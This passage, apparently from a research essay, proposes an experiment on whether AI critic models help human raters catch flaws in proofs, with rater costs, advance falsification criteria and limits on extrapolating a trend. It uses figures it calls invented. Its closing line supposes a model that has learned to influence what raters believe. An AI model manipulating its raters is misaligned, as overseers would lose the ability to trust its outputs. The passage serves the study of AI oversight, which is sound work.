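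The fourth model could be an existing one, which would save months of waiting, as long as the researchers collected no judgements on its work until they had published their prediction. A test on the next release would be more convincing, because its training might differ in ways nobody had allowed for.

The same raters would then judge 200 new proofs with no help, with the reminders, with critic 3 and with critic 4. This adds 2,400 judgements, for a total of 11,400 and about 22,800 hours. If the three groups earned $40, $70 and $120 an hour, their pay would total about $1.75 million. By comparison, *Human-AI Complementarity* recruited raters for 800 hours in its first unassisted round. Checking the proofs and training models on the labels would cost extra.

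The researchers should also state in advance which results would count against critique assistance. A detection rate below 40 per cent at level 4 would mean that the method was failing faster than the trend implied. A detection rate within the predicted range would mean the same if the false alarm rate were well above its predicted level. If critic 4 did no better than the list of reminders, its criticisms would add nothing that raters could use. And if a model trained on assisted labels were no more accurate than one trained on unassisted labels of equal cost, catching more flaws would have little practical value.

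The method could also fail even if the results matched every prediction the formula made. With these invented figures, assisted raters would catch fewer than half of the flaws by level 6. A developer who needed them to catch 90 per cent should reject the method at level 1.

If the prediction for level 4 holds, the researchers can add the new data and predict level 5. Each success would make the trend more credible and support using critiques one level further on similar tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about a model ten levels ahead, or one that had learned to influence what raters believe.
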